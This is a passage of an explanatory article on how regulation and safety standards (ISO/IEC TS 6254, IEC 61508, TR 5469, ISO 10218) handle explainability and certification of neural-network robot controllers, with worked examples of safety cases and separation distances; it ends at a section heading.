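# Explainability requirements for learned robot controllers in regulation and safety standards

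## What explaining a learned controller means, and how machines are certified

Explainability requirements for robots are rules in law or technical standards that require a maker to give some audience the reasons for a machine's behaviour. They are hardest to meet for learned controllers, which are software that chooses a machine's actions, in whole or in part, with a model trained on data. The model is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. In an end-to-end model, a single network turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Engineers can measure what such a network does but can seldom tell why from its parameters, and regulators wrote most safety rules for machines whose makers could explain their behaviour.

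### One robot arm, two controllers

For example, a robot arm on a kitchen counter might move cups from a table to a shelf. In the first version, a programmer has written the controller as rules. One rule stops the motors when a sensor detects a person within one metre, and another closes the gripper when the camera software detects a cup beneath it. An inspector can open the program, find the one-metre threshold and ask who chose it and why. She can follow each branch and look for situations that no rule covers, such as two people approaching from opposite sides. If the arm hits somebody, she can trace the motor command back to the rule that issued it, and then to the sensor reading. Each step of the decision is written in the program, though the rules may still be bad and a long enough program is hard to follow.

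π0.5 could control the same arm. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) analyses it and one other current robot model. A vision part with 400 million parameters and a language part with 2.6 billion turn camera images and a written instruction into internal values, from which a 300-million-parameter "action expert" produces the motion. The action expert starts from random noise and shifts it, step by step, towards a short sequence of movements. In training, engineers blend a recorded movement x₁ with noise x₀ in varying proportions, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement.

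The inspector who opens this controller finds about 3.3 billion numbers. No line contains a one-metre threshold, and nothing marks where one would be. She could print everything, including the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to produce an output. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) grant that such a printout is technically an explanation drawn from inside the system, but add that nobody could understand or use it for any but trivial problems.

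Experiments can reveal somewhat more. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and corrupted the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or naming an object that was not in the scene. They then ran each of two models on the true instruction, stored the values at one layer, and inserted them into a run on the corrupted instruction. If the insertion changes the output a lot, the movement depends on information in that layer. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but comparatively little to the name of an absent object. That weak reaction would matter to an inspector because it suggests that what the camera shows can outweigh the noun in the command. Wulff and Cangelosi note that the method shows where language influences the action, but not whether the model interprets the language correctly. Robot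 models are also harder to interpret than chatbots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains that researchers can relate a language model's words to its internal states, whereas the meaning of a robot model's motions appears only after many further steps have gone right.

### Five meanings of explainability

Suppose the arm swings into somebody's wrist, and people demand an explanation. They may want any of five things:

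1. An account of the design and its development: what the makers wanted the arm to do, which data they trained it on and how they tested it.
2. An interpretable model: a controller whose workings a person can follow from input to output.
3. A causal account of the failure: what in the arm, or in its training, produced this swing.
4. A message to the person who uses the arm or stands near it, such as a spoken reason, a warning light or a manual.
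5. A record from which an investigator can reconstruct what the arm sensed and did.

A maker can supply the design account, the message and the record for a network that nobody understands. Only the interpretable model strictly requires that someone understand the network, though a causal account is hard to give without that understanding. A law that requires "explainability" without defining it therefore leaves largely unsettled what a maker must provide.

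In TS 6254:2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC tried to settle the confusing vocabulary. They define explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not satisfy a cook. A model has intrinsic interpretability if its criteria and decision process are in an intelligible form. A note adds that models with millions of parameters do not usually qualify, and π0.5 has billions. A model without intrinsic interpretability is an "opaque box". The document also defines simulatability as a person's ability to apply the model's criteria mentally and arrive at its output, which is easy with the one-metre rule.

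In TS 6254, ISO/IEC separate transparency from explainability. Transparency means that relevant people receive appropriate information about a system, which can include design choices, data sources and limitations, so the design account falls under it. The engineering body IEEE divides the terms differently in its own transparency standard, IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) lists as active. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, in which explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. An analysis that only engineers can follow would therefore count as explainability for ISO/IEC but not in the IEEE draft. In August 2026, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, still found no universally applicable definition. They propose tying an explanation to a subject, a target group, a context and a goal. A requirement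 that omits the group or the goal gives a maker little guidance.

The distinction in TS 6254 that matters most for the causal account is between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. "The arm stopped because a hand was near the cup" works as a justification if a hand was there. But if the network was responding to glare from the tap, the sentence is not a rationale, and on a dull day the arm may not stop even when a hand is near the cup. Sheh and Monteath draw nearly the same distinction between introspective explanations and "post-hoc rationalisation". They argue that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision but only one matches the process behind it, and that the person who receives an explanation may be unable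 to tell which kind it is. They want introspective explanations for accident work and legal compliance.

They also want depth. In their example, the image recogniser on a military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that counted most shows investigators which parts of that one image the system used. An account that goes back to the training data may show them where else it will make the same mistake. The evidence is uneven on whether existing methods recover the true causes of a network's behaviour. The quick approximation that Wulff and Cangelosi tried agreed closely with the exact method on the other model, GR00T N1.7, but not on π0.5.

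Explanations for users are held to a looser standard of truth. Sheh and Monteath think that a service robot may do better to give a plausible reason that its user accepts than to give the true one, and ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Such explanations are risky, and in a draft of TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) listed over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among their concerns. The IEEE draft sets four levels for users: a manual (level 1), an interactive simulation (level 2), a function that answers "why did you just do that?" (level 3), and one that answers "what would you do if…?" (level 4). For bystanders, the lowest level requires only that people be unlikely to mistake the machine for something else. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with only a decent manual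 would pass. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would therefore mislead.

The draft also sets levels for accident investigators, and here each level includes most of what the lower ones require. From lowest to highest, they add a recording of the robot's surroundings; a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs; a log of high-level decisions in a standard format; the reasons for those decisions; and tools for viewing it all. Engineers can build the first two levels without understanding how the controller works. Logging reasons requires access to the controller's internal processes, and an end-to-end model may not have a separate "high-level decision" to log. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) leaves out the recorder on the ground that explanations do not depend on one. That is fair as a point about the word "explanation", but an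 investigator without a record may not know what there is to explain.

### What binds a maker, and who checks

How binding a requirement is depends on the kind of document that contains it. A law binds everyone within its scope. The meaning of "regulation" varies. In the European Union, a regulation is itself a law that applies directly in every member state. In the United States, an agency writes regulations under powers granted by statute. A UN Regulation on vehicles is made under a 1958 treaty and binds the countries that apply it. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. According to the United Nations notice (2026), the draft counts as adopted unless the treaty's parties block it within six months.

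A standard is a document that experts in a standards body agree on, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. ISO also publishes technical specifications, which cover subjects that are still developing or lack full agreement, and technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. Both rank below a full International Standard. TS 6254 is a technical specification and is mostly a catalogue of methods. It does not by itself give an authority grounds to refuse a robot.

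A national standard can be mandatory, as China's GB 44721:2026 on automated driving is. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The EU has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, the Commission asks one of three European bodies to write a standard and publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who then follows the standard is presumed to conform to the law behind it. Using the standard is voluntary, but a maker who takes another route has more to document. Under a 2008 EU decision, the legal requirements themselves must be precise enough for assessors to apply without any standard.

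The European Union and the United States differ in who certifies that a car complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) provides for type approval, in which a public authority certifies a type of vehicle before sale. Designated technical services carry out tests for the authority, and the maker issues a certificate that each car it builds matches the approved type. In the United States, the maker certifies its own vehicles against the federal safety standards and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance but can impose penalties afterwards.

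Conformity assessment, the EU procedure for many other products, can involve either self-certification or outside approval. The maker analyses the risks, checks the product against the rules and puts the results in a technical file. For some products, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, the maker may do all this alone. Others require a notified body, which the European Commission's *Notified bodies* page describes as an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before they reach the market. The route affects when an outsider can first ask questions about an opaque controller. An approval authority can withhold its certificate until it is satisfied with the answers, whereas under self-certification outside questioning might begin only after a crash.

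### The safety case

Whoever does the judging, the maker increasingly presents its evidence as a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, with a body of evidence behind it, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a given application and environment. The practice grew out of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and lists rail, nuclear, medical and automotive firms among the present users. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, builds the argument from claims, arguments and evidence. For the kitchen arm, with invented figures, a fragment might run:

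- Claim: the arm will not injure a person who walks up to it in this kitchen.
- Argument: a separate scanner cuts the motor power whenever a person comes within one metre, whatever the network commands, and the arm then stops before the person can reach it.
- Evidence: in 2,000 test approaches at walking speed, the scanner cut the power and the arm stopped in time on every occasion.

The network appears in this argument only as something the scanner overrides. The cut-off is a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly, and the standard IEC 61508 grades the reliability they need in four safety integrity levels. An inspector can examine the scanner much as she examined the written rules, so the maker has shown something about safety without explaining any of the robot's movements.

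She can also challenge each line. The claim covers only people who walk, but a child may run. The argument assumes that stopping is always safe, which is false if the arm is holding a pan of hot oil. The evidence, 2,000 independent trials without a failure, supports only a failure rate below roughly 1 in 670 approaches at 95 per cent confidence, and a busy kitchen might see that many approaches in a week. The scanner cannot support a claim such as "the arm never hands a guest a cracked glass", because that depends on which glass the network picks.

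Makers keep such claims manageable by limiting where they apply. For automated vehicles, the limit is the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that the makers designed the system for. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes how the draft UN rules link this domain to a safety case and in-service monitoring. In this monitoring, the maker collects safety data after release, reports incidents to the authorities and revises its list of hazards. The rules also call for a safety management system, the maker's documented processes for managing safety over the product's life. According to a March 2026 UN session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these instruments than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

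None of them inherently requires anyone to be able to read the network. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) listed among its open challenges whether, and how far, certification needs explainability, and how anyone would explain what happened after an accident. Learned controllers are now on roads and in factories, so authorities have to decide case by case what to accept as evidence that a maker understands its machine when nobody can explain the network.

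## Functional safety: IEC 61508 and its guidance on AI

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems, including software, that carry out safety functions. The scanner on the kitchen arm is one such system. Committees base industry-specific standards on IEC 61508, so its assumptions about software also shape those standards. Part 3, which covers software, assumes at most steps that someone can read the program. ISO and IEC have published guidance for programs that nobody can read and are now drafting requirements for them.

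### What a safety integrity level means

A manufacturer starts from the hazards, works out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assigns the function one of four safety integrity levels. In the 2010 edition, each level sets a range for how likely the function is to fail dangerously. A low-demand function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, is needed no more than once a year. The stop on a robot that works among people is needed far more often, so its target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

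| Level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure each time | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At safety integrity level 2, a robot's stop function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous work. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of Part 3, keeps the lowest targets for a single system at a 10⁻⁵ probability of dangerous failure on demand and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The draft's stated reason is that relatively complex systems cannot do better at present.

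Such figures suit hardware, because relays and sensors wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but if a programmer types the wrong threshold, the program will fail whenever the same circumstances recur, until someone changes the design. The standard calls this a systematic failure. In the draft, IEC accepts that nobody can in general assign a probability to systematic failures. The standard instead prescribes ways to avoid and control them, based on industrial experience and judgement, and a maker who has met all the requirements may claim the target. Level 3 software is therefore software that engineers developed by methods they consider strict enough for level 3, usually without anyone having measured its failure rate.

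According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial, and the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal structure resists analysis. The maker of a neural network therefore may not be able to skip the standard's methods and just measure how often the network fails.

### Which steps need a readable program

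Under Part 3, engineers first specify what the software must do for safety and plan how they will validate it. They design the architecture, choose languages and tools, write the code, and test each module alone, then the modules together, then the software on its hardware. Others verify the results along the way, and a functional safety assessment follows. Engineers must also be able to trace each safety requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In the third edition, IEC moves this traceability out of the individual phases into a new table of activities for the whole software life cycle.

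Annex tables list techniques for each phase and rate them at each safety integrity level as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or with no recommendation for or against. For example, the 2010 edition gives no recommendation on using formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) for the requirements specification at level 1, but highly recommends them at level 4. A maker who omits a highly recommended technique or uses one that is not recommended has to justify the choice.

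To see what these steps assume, suppose one kitchen arm has a written stop rule and another has a network trained to recognise people and trigger the stop.

| Step | Written stop rule | Trained person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Stop if a person comes within one metre" | The same sentence, but the training examples settle what counts as a person |
| Traceability | The requirement leads to a few lines of code | No identifiable group of weights carries out the requirement |
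| Review and static analysis | A reviewer can spot a threshold entered in feet | A reviewer can check the program that runs the network, but cannot read the weights |
| Structural testing | Tests exercise every branch | Running every line of code reveals little about how the network responds to new images |
| Black-box testing | Tests compare inputs with outputs | Tests compare inputs with outputs |
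| Modification | An engineer works out what a changed line affects | New training examples can alter responses that engineers had already tested |

Only black-box testing carries over unchanged to learned controllers, but testers still need to know which situations to try. The loss of separate parts may matter more than it first appears. In ordinary safety software, engineers design a measure against each hazard and try to keep the measures from interfering with one another, so that they can test each one alone. With a learned detector, engineers who add training images of crouching people cannot be sure that the images had the intended effect, or that the detector still recognises people on ladders.

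The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in only one row of its tables of recommended techniques, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in the software architecture table. The row makes no recommendation at safety integrity level 1 and lists the technique as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, though a manufacturer may still use it if it can justify the choice. The row covers only AI that corrects faults while a system runs, so it gives no method for developing, for example, a person detector.

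### Three uses, six levels and three classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, addresses that gap. It is only a technical report, but Ladkin points out that courts and other outside bodies take such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done. It covers AI used inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions.

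ISO/IEC then give an example classification scheme with two axes. One axis is the usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in safety. The robot examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On a robot, for example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens |
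| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool proposes test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steers the arm and so influences how often the stop must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer counts cups |

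The other axis is the class of technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear function with hand-set parameters. Class II covers AI for which those standards do not suffice, but engineers can identify further methods that reduce risk enough. Class III covers AI for which they know of no such methods.

Existing standards apply to class I at every usage level, and to all three classes at level D. For class II at levels A1 to C, the maker has to assemble an appropriate set of requirements from existing safety concepts and the methods that TR 5469 reviews. For class III at those levels, no adequate set was known when TR 5469 was published. TR 5469 also restricts learning at levels A1 to C to the period before use, so a controller that keeps learning during use fits only at level D.

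A network's class depends on what engineers know how to verify and on how much risk they must remove. The same detector might be class II if the stop needs safety integrity level 1 and class III if it needs level 3. ISO/IEC give no numerical threshold for when the extra methods are good enough, so competent assessors could disagree.

The boundary between levels C and D also matters for robots like the kitchen arm, where an opaque network moves the arm and a conventional scanner stops it. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often a safety system has to act. A network that keeps swinging the arm towards people raises that rate. At level C, a class III network has no accepted route, whereas at level D the maker can rely on existing standards for the scanner. The maker's best argument for level D is probably that it designed the scanner for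 the worst demand the arm could create, so nothing the network does can weaken the protection.

### Classifying a person detector

When a robot arm's network detects people and triggers the stop, the usage level is A1, because the AI works inside a safety function and its decision takes effect without human approval. The level would be A2 if a conventional scanner triggered the stop and the network only checked the scanner's lens.

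The detector is harder to classify because it has several layers, which can fall into different classes. ISO/IEC note that the C++ libraries that execute a network are in class I because engineers can review them in the ordinary way, while a deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III. The detector's model cannot be class I because nobody can check its weights line by line. To claim class II, the maker must show that other methods reduce the risk enough.

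The maker can organise that work by the "three-stage realization principle", which divides an AI system into data acquisition, the induction of knowledge from data and human expertise (including training), and the processing that generates outputs. At each stage, the maker chooses the desired properties, breaks them down into topics, finds methods for each topic and derives criteria for accepting the results. The maker then makes an overall argument linking those criteria to a general standard of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This argument can take the form of an assurance case, much like the safety case for the kitchen arm.

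For data acquisition, the maker goes back to its hazard analysis. Suppose this identified people who crouch, people half hidden by a door, and children. ISO/IEC list four things to check:

- whether the data contain every such scenario;
- whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each;
- whether there are enough examples, and diverse enough ones;
- whether the results stay stable when an image changes in ways that should not matter.

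A data set with thousands of crouching adults in good light might pass on quantity and still fail on variation.

During training, the maker guards against overfitting, in which a network learns its examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Keeping training and test data independent helps to expose overfitting, as can using separate teams for development and testing. Even well-chosen data do not guarantee that the network learned the intended behaviour, so the maker then tests it on a large database. ISO/IEC recommend basing the database's size on the target failure rate and the desired statistical confidence. For the final stopping test on site, they suggest a number of repetitions.

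If the stop needs integrity level 2 and one person approaches every hour, the detector must miss fewer than one approach in a million, even if the entire allowance for failures goes to the detector. The maker would need about three million independent test approaches without a miss to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence.

Once the arm is in use, a monitor can check for images unlike those in training and stop the arm when it finds one. Stopping is a convenient fallback because it needs no second decision about where to move. But the monitor has to detect the problem, and ISO/IEC warn that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A second network can help if it doesn't fail on the same inputs as the first, so ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, sensors, labelling rules and training data for the two networks.

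The surroundings may also change after release. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a model uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may come to a machine. If someone later raises the machine's speed, the sensor readings look the same, but the old safe distance is too short. The kitchen arm would have the same problem if its owner installed faster motors, and no explanation of the original network would reveal it.

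With all this evidence, the detector could be class II, though TR 5469 does not guarantee it. If the maker cannot justify that class, it can redesign the machine so that the risk no longer depends on the model, which moves the AI to level C. ISO/IEC suggest this approach for systems that are hard to test.

### Explainability as one property among several

ISO/IEC discuss explainability alongside the level of automation, the complexity of the environment, resistance to malicious inputs, the hardware and the maturity of the technology. They say an evaluation should consider whether the information is sufficient, correct, complete and reproducible, whether the intended recipient can understand it, and whether it is adequate for the confidence required. The recipient may be a developer, an emergency responder or a bystander.

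ISO/IEC say that if people could completely explain a trained model's behaviour, engineers could in theory treat it as class I and apply the existing standards. A person might also extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. But ISO/IEC consider analysing the finished model to be generally the harder approach, and they think it impractical at present to require sufficient explanations for every class II system. Most of their guidance on verification concerns indirect evidence from the data, the development process and testing. For explainability itself, they describe a documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is, weighed against the consequences of a bad decision. This evaluation also helps engineers choose between models and investigate failures.

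Partial explanations are still useful. A heat map of the internal nodes behind a decision might show that the person detector responds to bright work vests more than to bodies, and the maker could then collect images of people in dark clothes. ISO/IEC do not accept such evidence as sufficient on its own to justify a claim of safety, because unexplained processing elsewhere in the network may invalidate an explanation drawn from its middle layers. The same objection would apply to the layer experiments that Wulff and Cangelosi ran on π0.5 if a maker offered them as proof.

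### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at an engineering firm, thinks TR 5469 is based on the wrong picture of an AI system. He reads the document as describing a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. He calls the model an "oracular subsystem" because the algorithm consults it as people might consult an oracle. This picture fits some theorem provers, in which a general logic engine consults specialised procedures for tasks such as arithmetic. Ladkin argues that it does not fit adaptive control, where a network helps to steer a machine and may keep adjusting itself.

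Ladkin's examples include a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. One aim was to let the pilot fly with normal control inputs after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces. The adaptive system interpreted the pilot's intent and used a different combination of surfaces and engine thrust. Ladkin notes that such a controller does not query a model. It receives information fixed in advance, issues commands to the machine, and gets the results back through the sensors. The controller contains the AI, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. He concludes that the considerations in TR 5469 do not, as they stand, apply to adaptive controllers, and that publishing the report will leave their safety inadequately addressed.

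Part of this objection does not apply to the published text. Ladkin quotes a passage about "an algorithm and a model" and once mentions "the draft TR", so he seems to have worked at least partly from an earlier version. In the published version, ISO/IEC describe a model together with its parameters, say that the parameters often contain the safety-related knowledge, and call assessing complex learned parameters a major challenge. A neural controller fits that description. Ladkin's "irreconcilable difference" is that an oracle outputs predictions while a controller outputs commands, but he grants that the passage gives prediction only as an example.

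His case is stronger on feedback. In a note to the three-stage diagram, ISO/IEC concede that the diagram omits feedback loops for systems that are closely tied to decisions or that change their surroundings. A robot controller fits both descriptions. A person detector's error on one image has little effect on the next image, but a controller's error changes where the arm is, and a series of small errors may carry it into positions that the training data never covered. High accuracy on recorded images is therefore stronger evidence for a detector than for a controller.

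TR 5469 gives a partial answer elsewhere. It recommends physical tests to catch effects such as hardware delays in feedback loops, and it describes supervisors based on control theory that keep a moving system inside a region from which it can still reach a safe state. These methods limit what a controller can do, but they don't explain how to show that the controller itself is good, which is close to what Ladkin says is missing.

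Ladkin proposes to assess models by precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is precise if the questions in its subject have determinate answers, and accurate if its answers match the world. It is traceable if it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning showing that its answers are correct or justified. A medical scanner's network might be accurate without being precise, since it can identify abnormal-looking scans correctly even though "abnormal" is vague. Ladkin asks that an adaptive controller be accurate on every input within its operating envelope, but leaves open how to turn that into a measure of risk. In the terms of TS 6254, a chain that justifies an answer need not be the rationale, so a traceable model could have reached its answer for other reasons.

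### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. According to IEC, the final votes on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, and Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected release date. Until then, the 2010 edition is the published standard.

The new edition borrows the classes from TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes". A 2025 draft of Part 1, whose scope the British standards body BSI put out for comment, applied the standard to class I software and, in combination with "the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", to class II software. The draft did not apply the standard to class III software, although the hardware that runs such software could still have a safety integrity level. The draft of Part 3 mentioned AI only in these references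 in the scope, which implies that the old row on fault correction no longer applies.

ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, as a technical specification, which can set requirements. They registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. Part 2 is guidance, and the proposal that BSI published for it repeats the three uses of AI from TR 5469. Part 3 gives examples of application. According to ISO/IEC, voting on the committee draft of Part 3, a stage well before publication, closed on 11 April 2026.

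Whether this makes the guidance binding depends on the wording. Under the draft scope, a maker that claimed to meet IEC 61508 with a class II network would also have to satisfy TS 22440. But IEC's summary of changes to the final text of Part 1 refers only to "external guidance" on AI, human factors and security, and a maker could read "guidance" as optional. If the third edition is published before TS 22440, makers of class II systems may also have to wait for TS 22440.

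Neither route helps a maker who wants to put a model like π0.5 inside a safety function but cannot find methods that reduce the risk enough. Its network would be class III, and the draft scope offers no way to claim conformity for such software. The practical choice is to keep the network out of the safety function and use something simpler to stop the robot.

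## Industrial robots and humanoids: safeguards around an unexplained policy

Factories have long protected people from robot arms with fences, scanners and speed limits, and these work just as well when a neural network chooses the arm's movements. Roboticists call whatever chooses the movements the policy, whether it is a list of programmed positions or a model like π0.5. A manufacturer can use a policy that nobody can explain and still show that a factory arm meets the main safety standard, ISO 10218. This approach works if stopping makes the robot safe and someone knows in advance what the robot will handle. Humanoids often don't meet the first condition, and general-purpose robots often don't meet the second.

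### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO published the current edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements* in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, which counts as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, in which an integrator has added a gripper, workpieces, a task program and other equipment. Both parts apply only to workplaces that the public cannot normally enter, so they would cover an arm packing cups in a factory but not the same arm on a home kitchen counter. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union published the references to both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. That made them harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive.

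The integrator starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and then equips the application with safety functions. Part 2 assigns each function a default level of reliability. The levels come from two standards that engineers can choose between: ISO 13849-1 grades functions in performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels. IBF Solutions gives these examples:

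| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that a protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

An integrator may choose a different level but has to support it with a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also relaxes the requirements for very weak robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. Every other industrial robot is in Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2.

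None of these requirements depends on how the policy works. The forewords to both parts of ISO 10218 list the main changes since 2011, including cybersecurity and collaborative applications, but not machine learning. No clause or annex title mentions machine learning, and none of the standards that ISO 10218 makes binding by reference is specifically about AI. ISO 12100 dates from 2010. ISO (2021) relates it to machine learning in a short technical report, TR 22100-5, and remarks there that machine learning "has not been a subject of machinery safety until now".

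TR 22100-5 covers learned software that acts within specific limits. One of its examples is a robot that works out how to load boxes of random sizes onto a pallet. ISO considers this use to have no effect on safety. The report does not apply to machine learning that can go beyond its limits with unpredictable effects, or to AI in safety-related sensors and controls. A robot arm with a learned controller arguably falls within the report's scope if separate safety functions limit the arm's speed and reach, because no output of the network can then take it past those limits.

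ISO 10218 requires explanations of the safeguards, but not of why a robot arm reached for one cup and not another. The maker must provide an instruction handbook, signs, warning devices and information on the safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues note that where contact with people is possible, the handbook must state figures such as effective masses and contact areas. Its readers are integrators, who need these figures to design the application, and the people who run it. Of the five meanings of explainability, these requirements cover parts of the design account and the message to users.

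### A separation distance, worked through

ISO 10218 describes three ways to protect people who share a space with robots. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. In power and force limiting, contact can happen, but the robot must not press or strike hard enough to injure. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so it is at rest before they can touch it.

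Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition makes the formulas for it a binding part of Part 2. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard version, which they use to find the highest safe speed at a given distance. Rearranged to give the distance, it reads:

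d = vₕ(T + vᵣ/a) + vᵣT + vᵣ²/2a + C

Here vₕ is the person's walking speed, vᵣ the robot's speed towards them, T the reaction time of the safety system, a the robot's braking deceleration and C a margin that must remain at the end. For their tests, Parma and colleagues assume a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. If the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s:

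- The arm needs 0.15 seconds to react and 0.40 seconds to brake, so it stops after 0.55 seconds.
- The person walks 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 metres in that time.
- The arm travels 0.15 metres before it starts to brake and 0.20 metres while braking.
- With the margin of 0.25 metres, the total is 1.48 metres.

The distance grows quickly with speed:

| Robot speed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.70 m |
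| 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.87 m |

With these figures, a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes within one metre would be enough only if the arm never exceeded about 0.56 m/s.

The safety controller's formula uses the robot's speed, the distance to the person and a few constants that engineers can measure or look up. If a policy commands 2 m/s while somebody stands 1.48 metres away, the safety controller holds the arm to 1 m/s or stops it. The formula does not include the policy, so the limit would be the same for π0.5, a recorded path or a random number generator.

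An inspector would therefore check the constants. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.65 metres before the arm stops, so 1.48 metres would be too little. Braking also depends on the arm's load and position, and a binding annex in Part 1 sets out how to measure stopping times and distances. The policy can still affect the result, because the arm may take longer to stop if the policy makes it lift something heavier than the load used in those tests.

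The sensor matters at least as much. In experiments, Parma and colleagues located people with a camera and software that tracks 18 points on the body, and checked the positions with a radar sensor. If a factory relied on a trained network to find people, the maker would need the evidence that TR 5469 describes for a learned detector. A conventional scanner avoids the need for that evidence but is somewhat less precise.

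The standard method can also make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of an arm picking and placing objects near a moving person. Under the usual speed limit, the arm ran at 15 per cent of its intended pace on average and finished 41 laps. They also tried a control barrier function, which predicts how close the person and the arm would get if the arm braked immediately, and allows only commands that keep the predicted gap above the margin. One version finished 994 laps but strayed far from the planned path. A second version, which could also slow the arm along its path, deviated 63 per cent less on average.

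Such a filter could also sit between a learned policy and the motors, and Parma and colleagues cite earlier work that used one to correct unsafe learned policies. But their version needs measurements of the person's acceleration and assumes that this acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. They rely on the margin to absorb the error. Gaining the extra laps would therefore require an assessor to check both the sensor and the constant-acceleration assumption.

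### What the robot is holding

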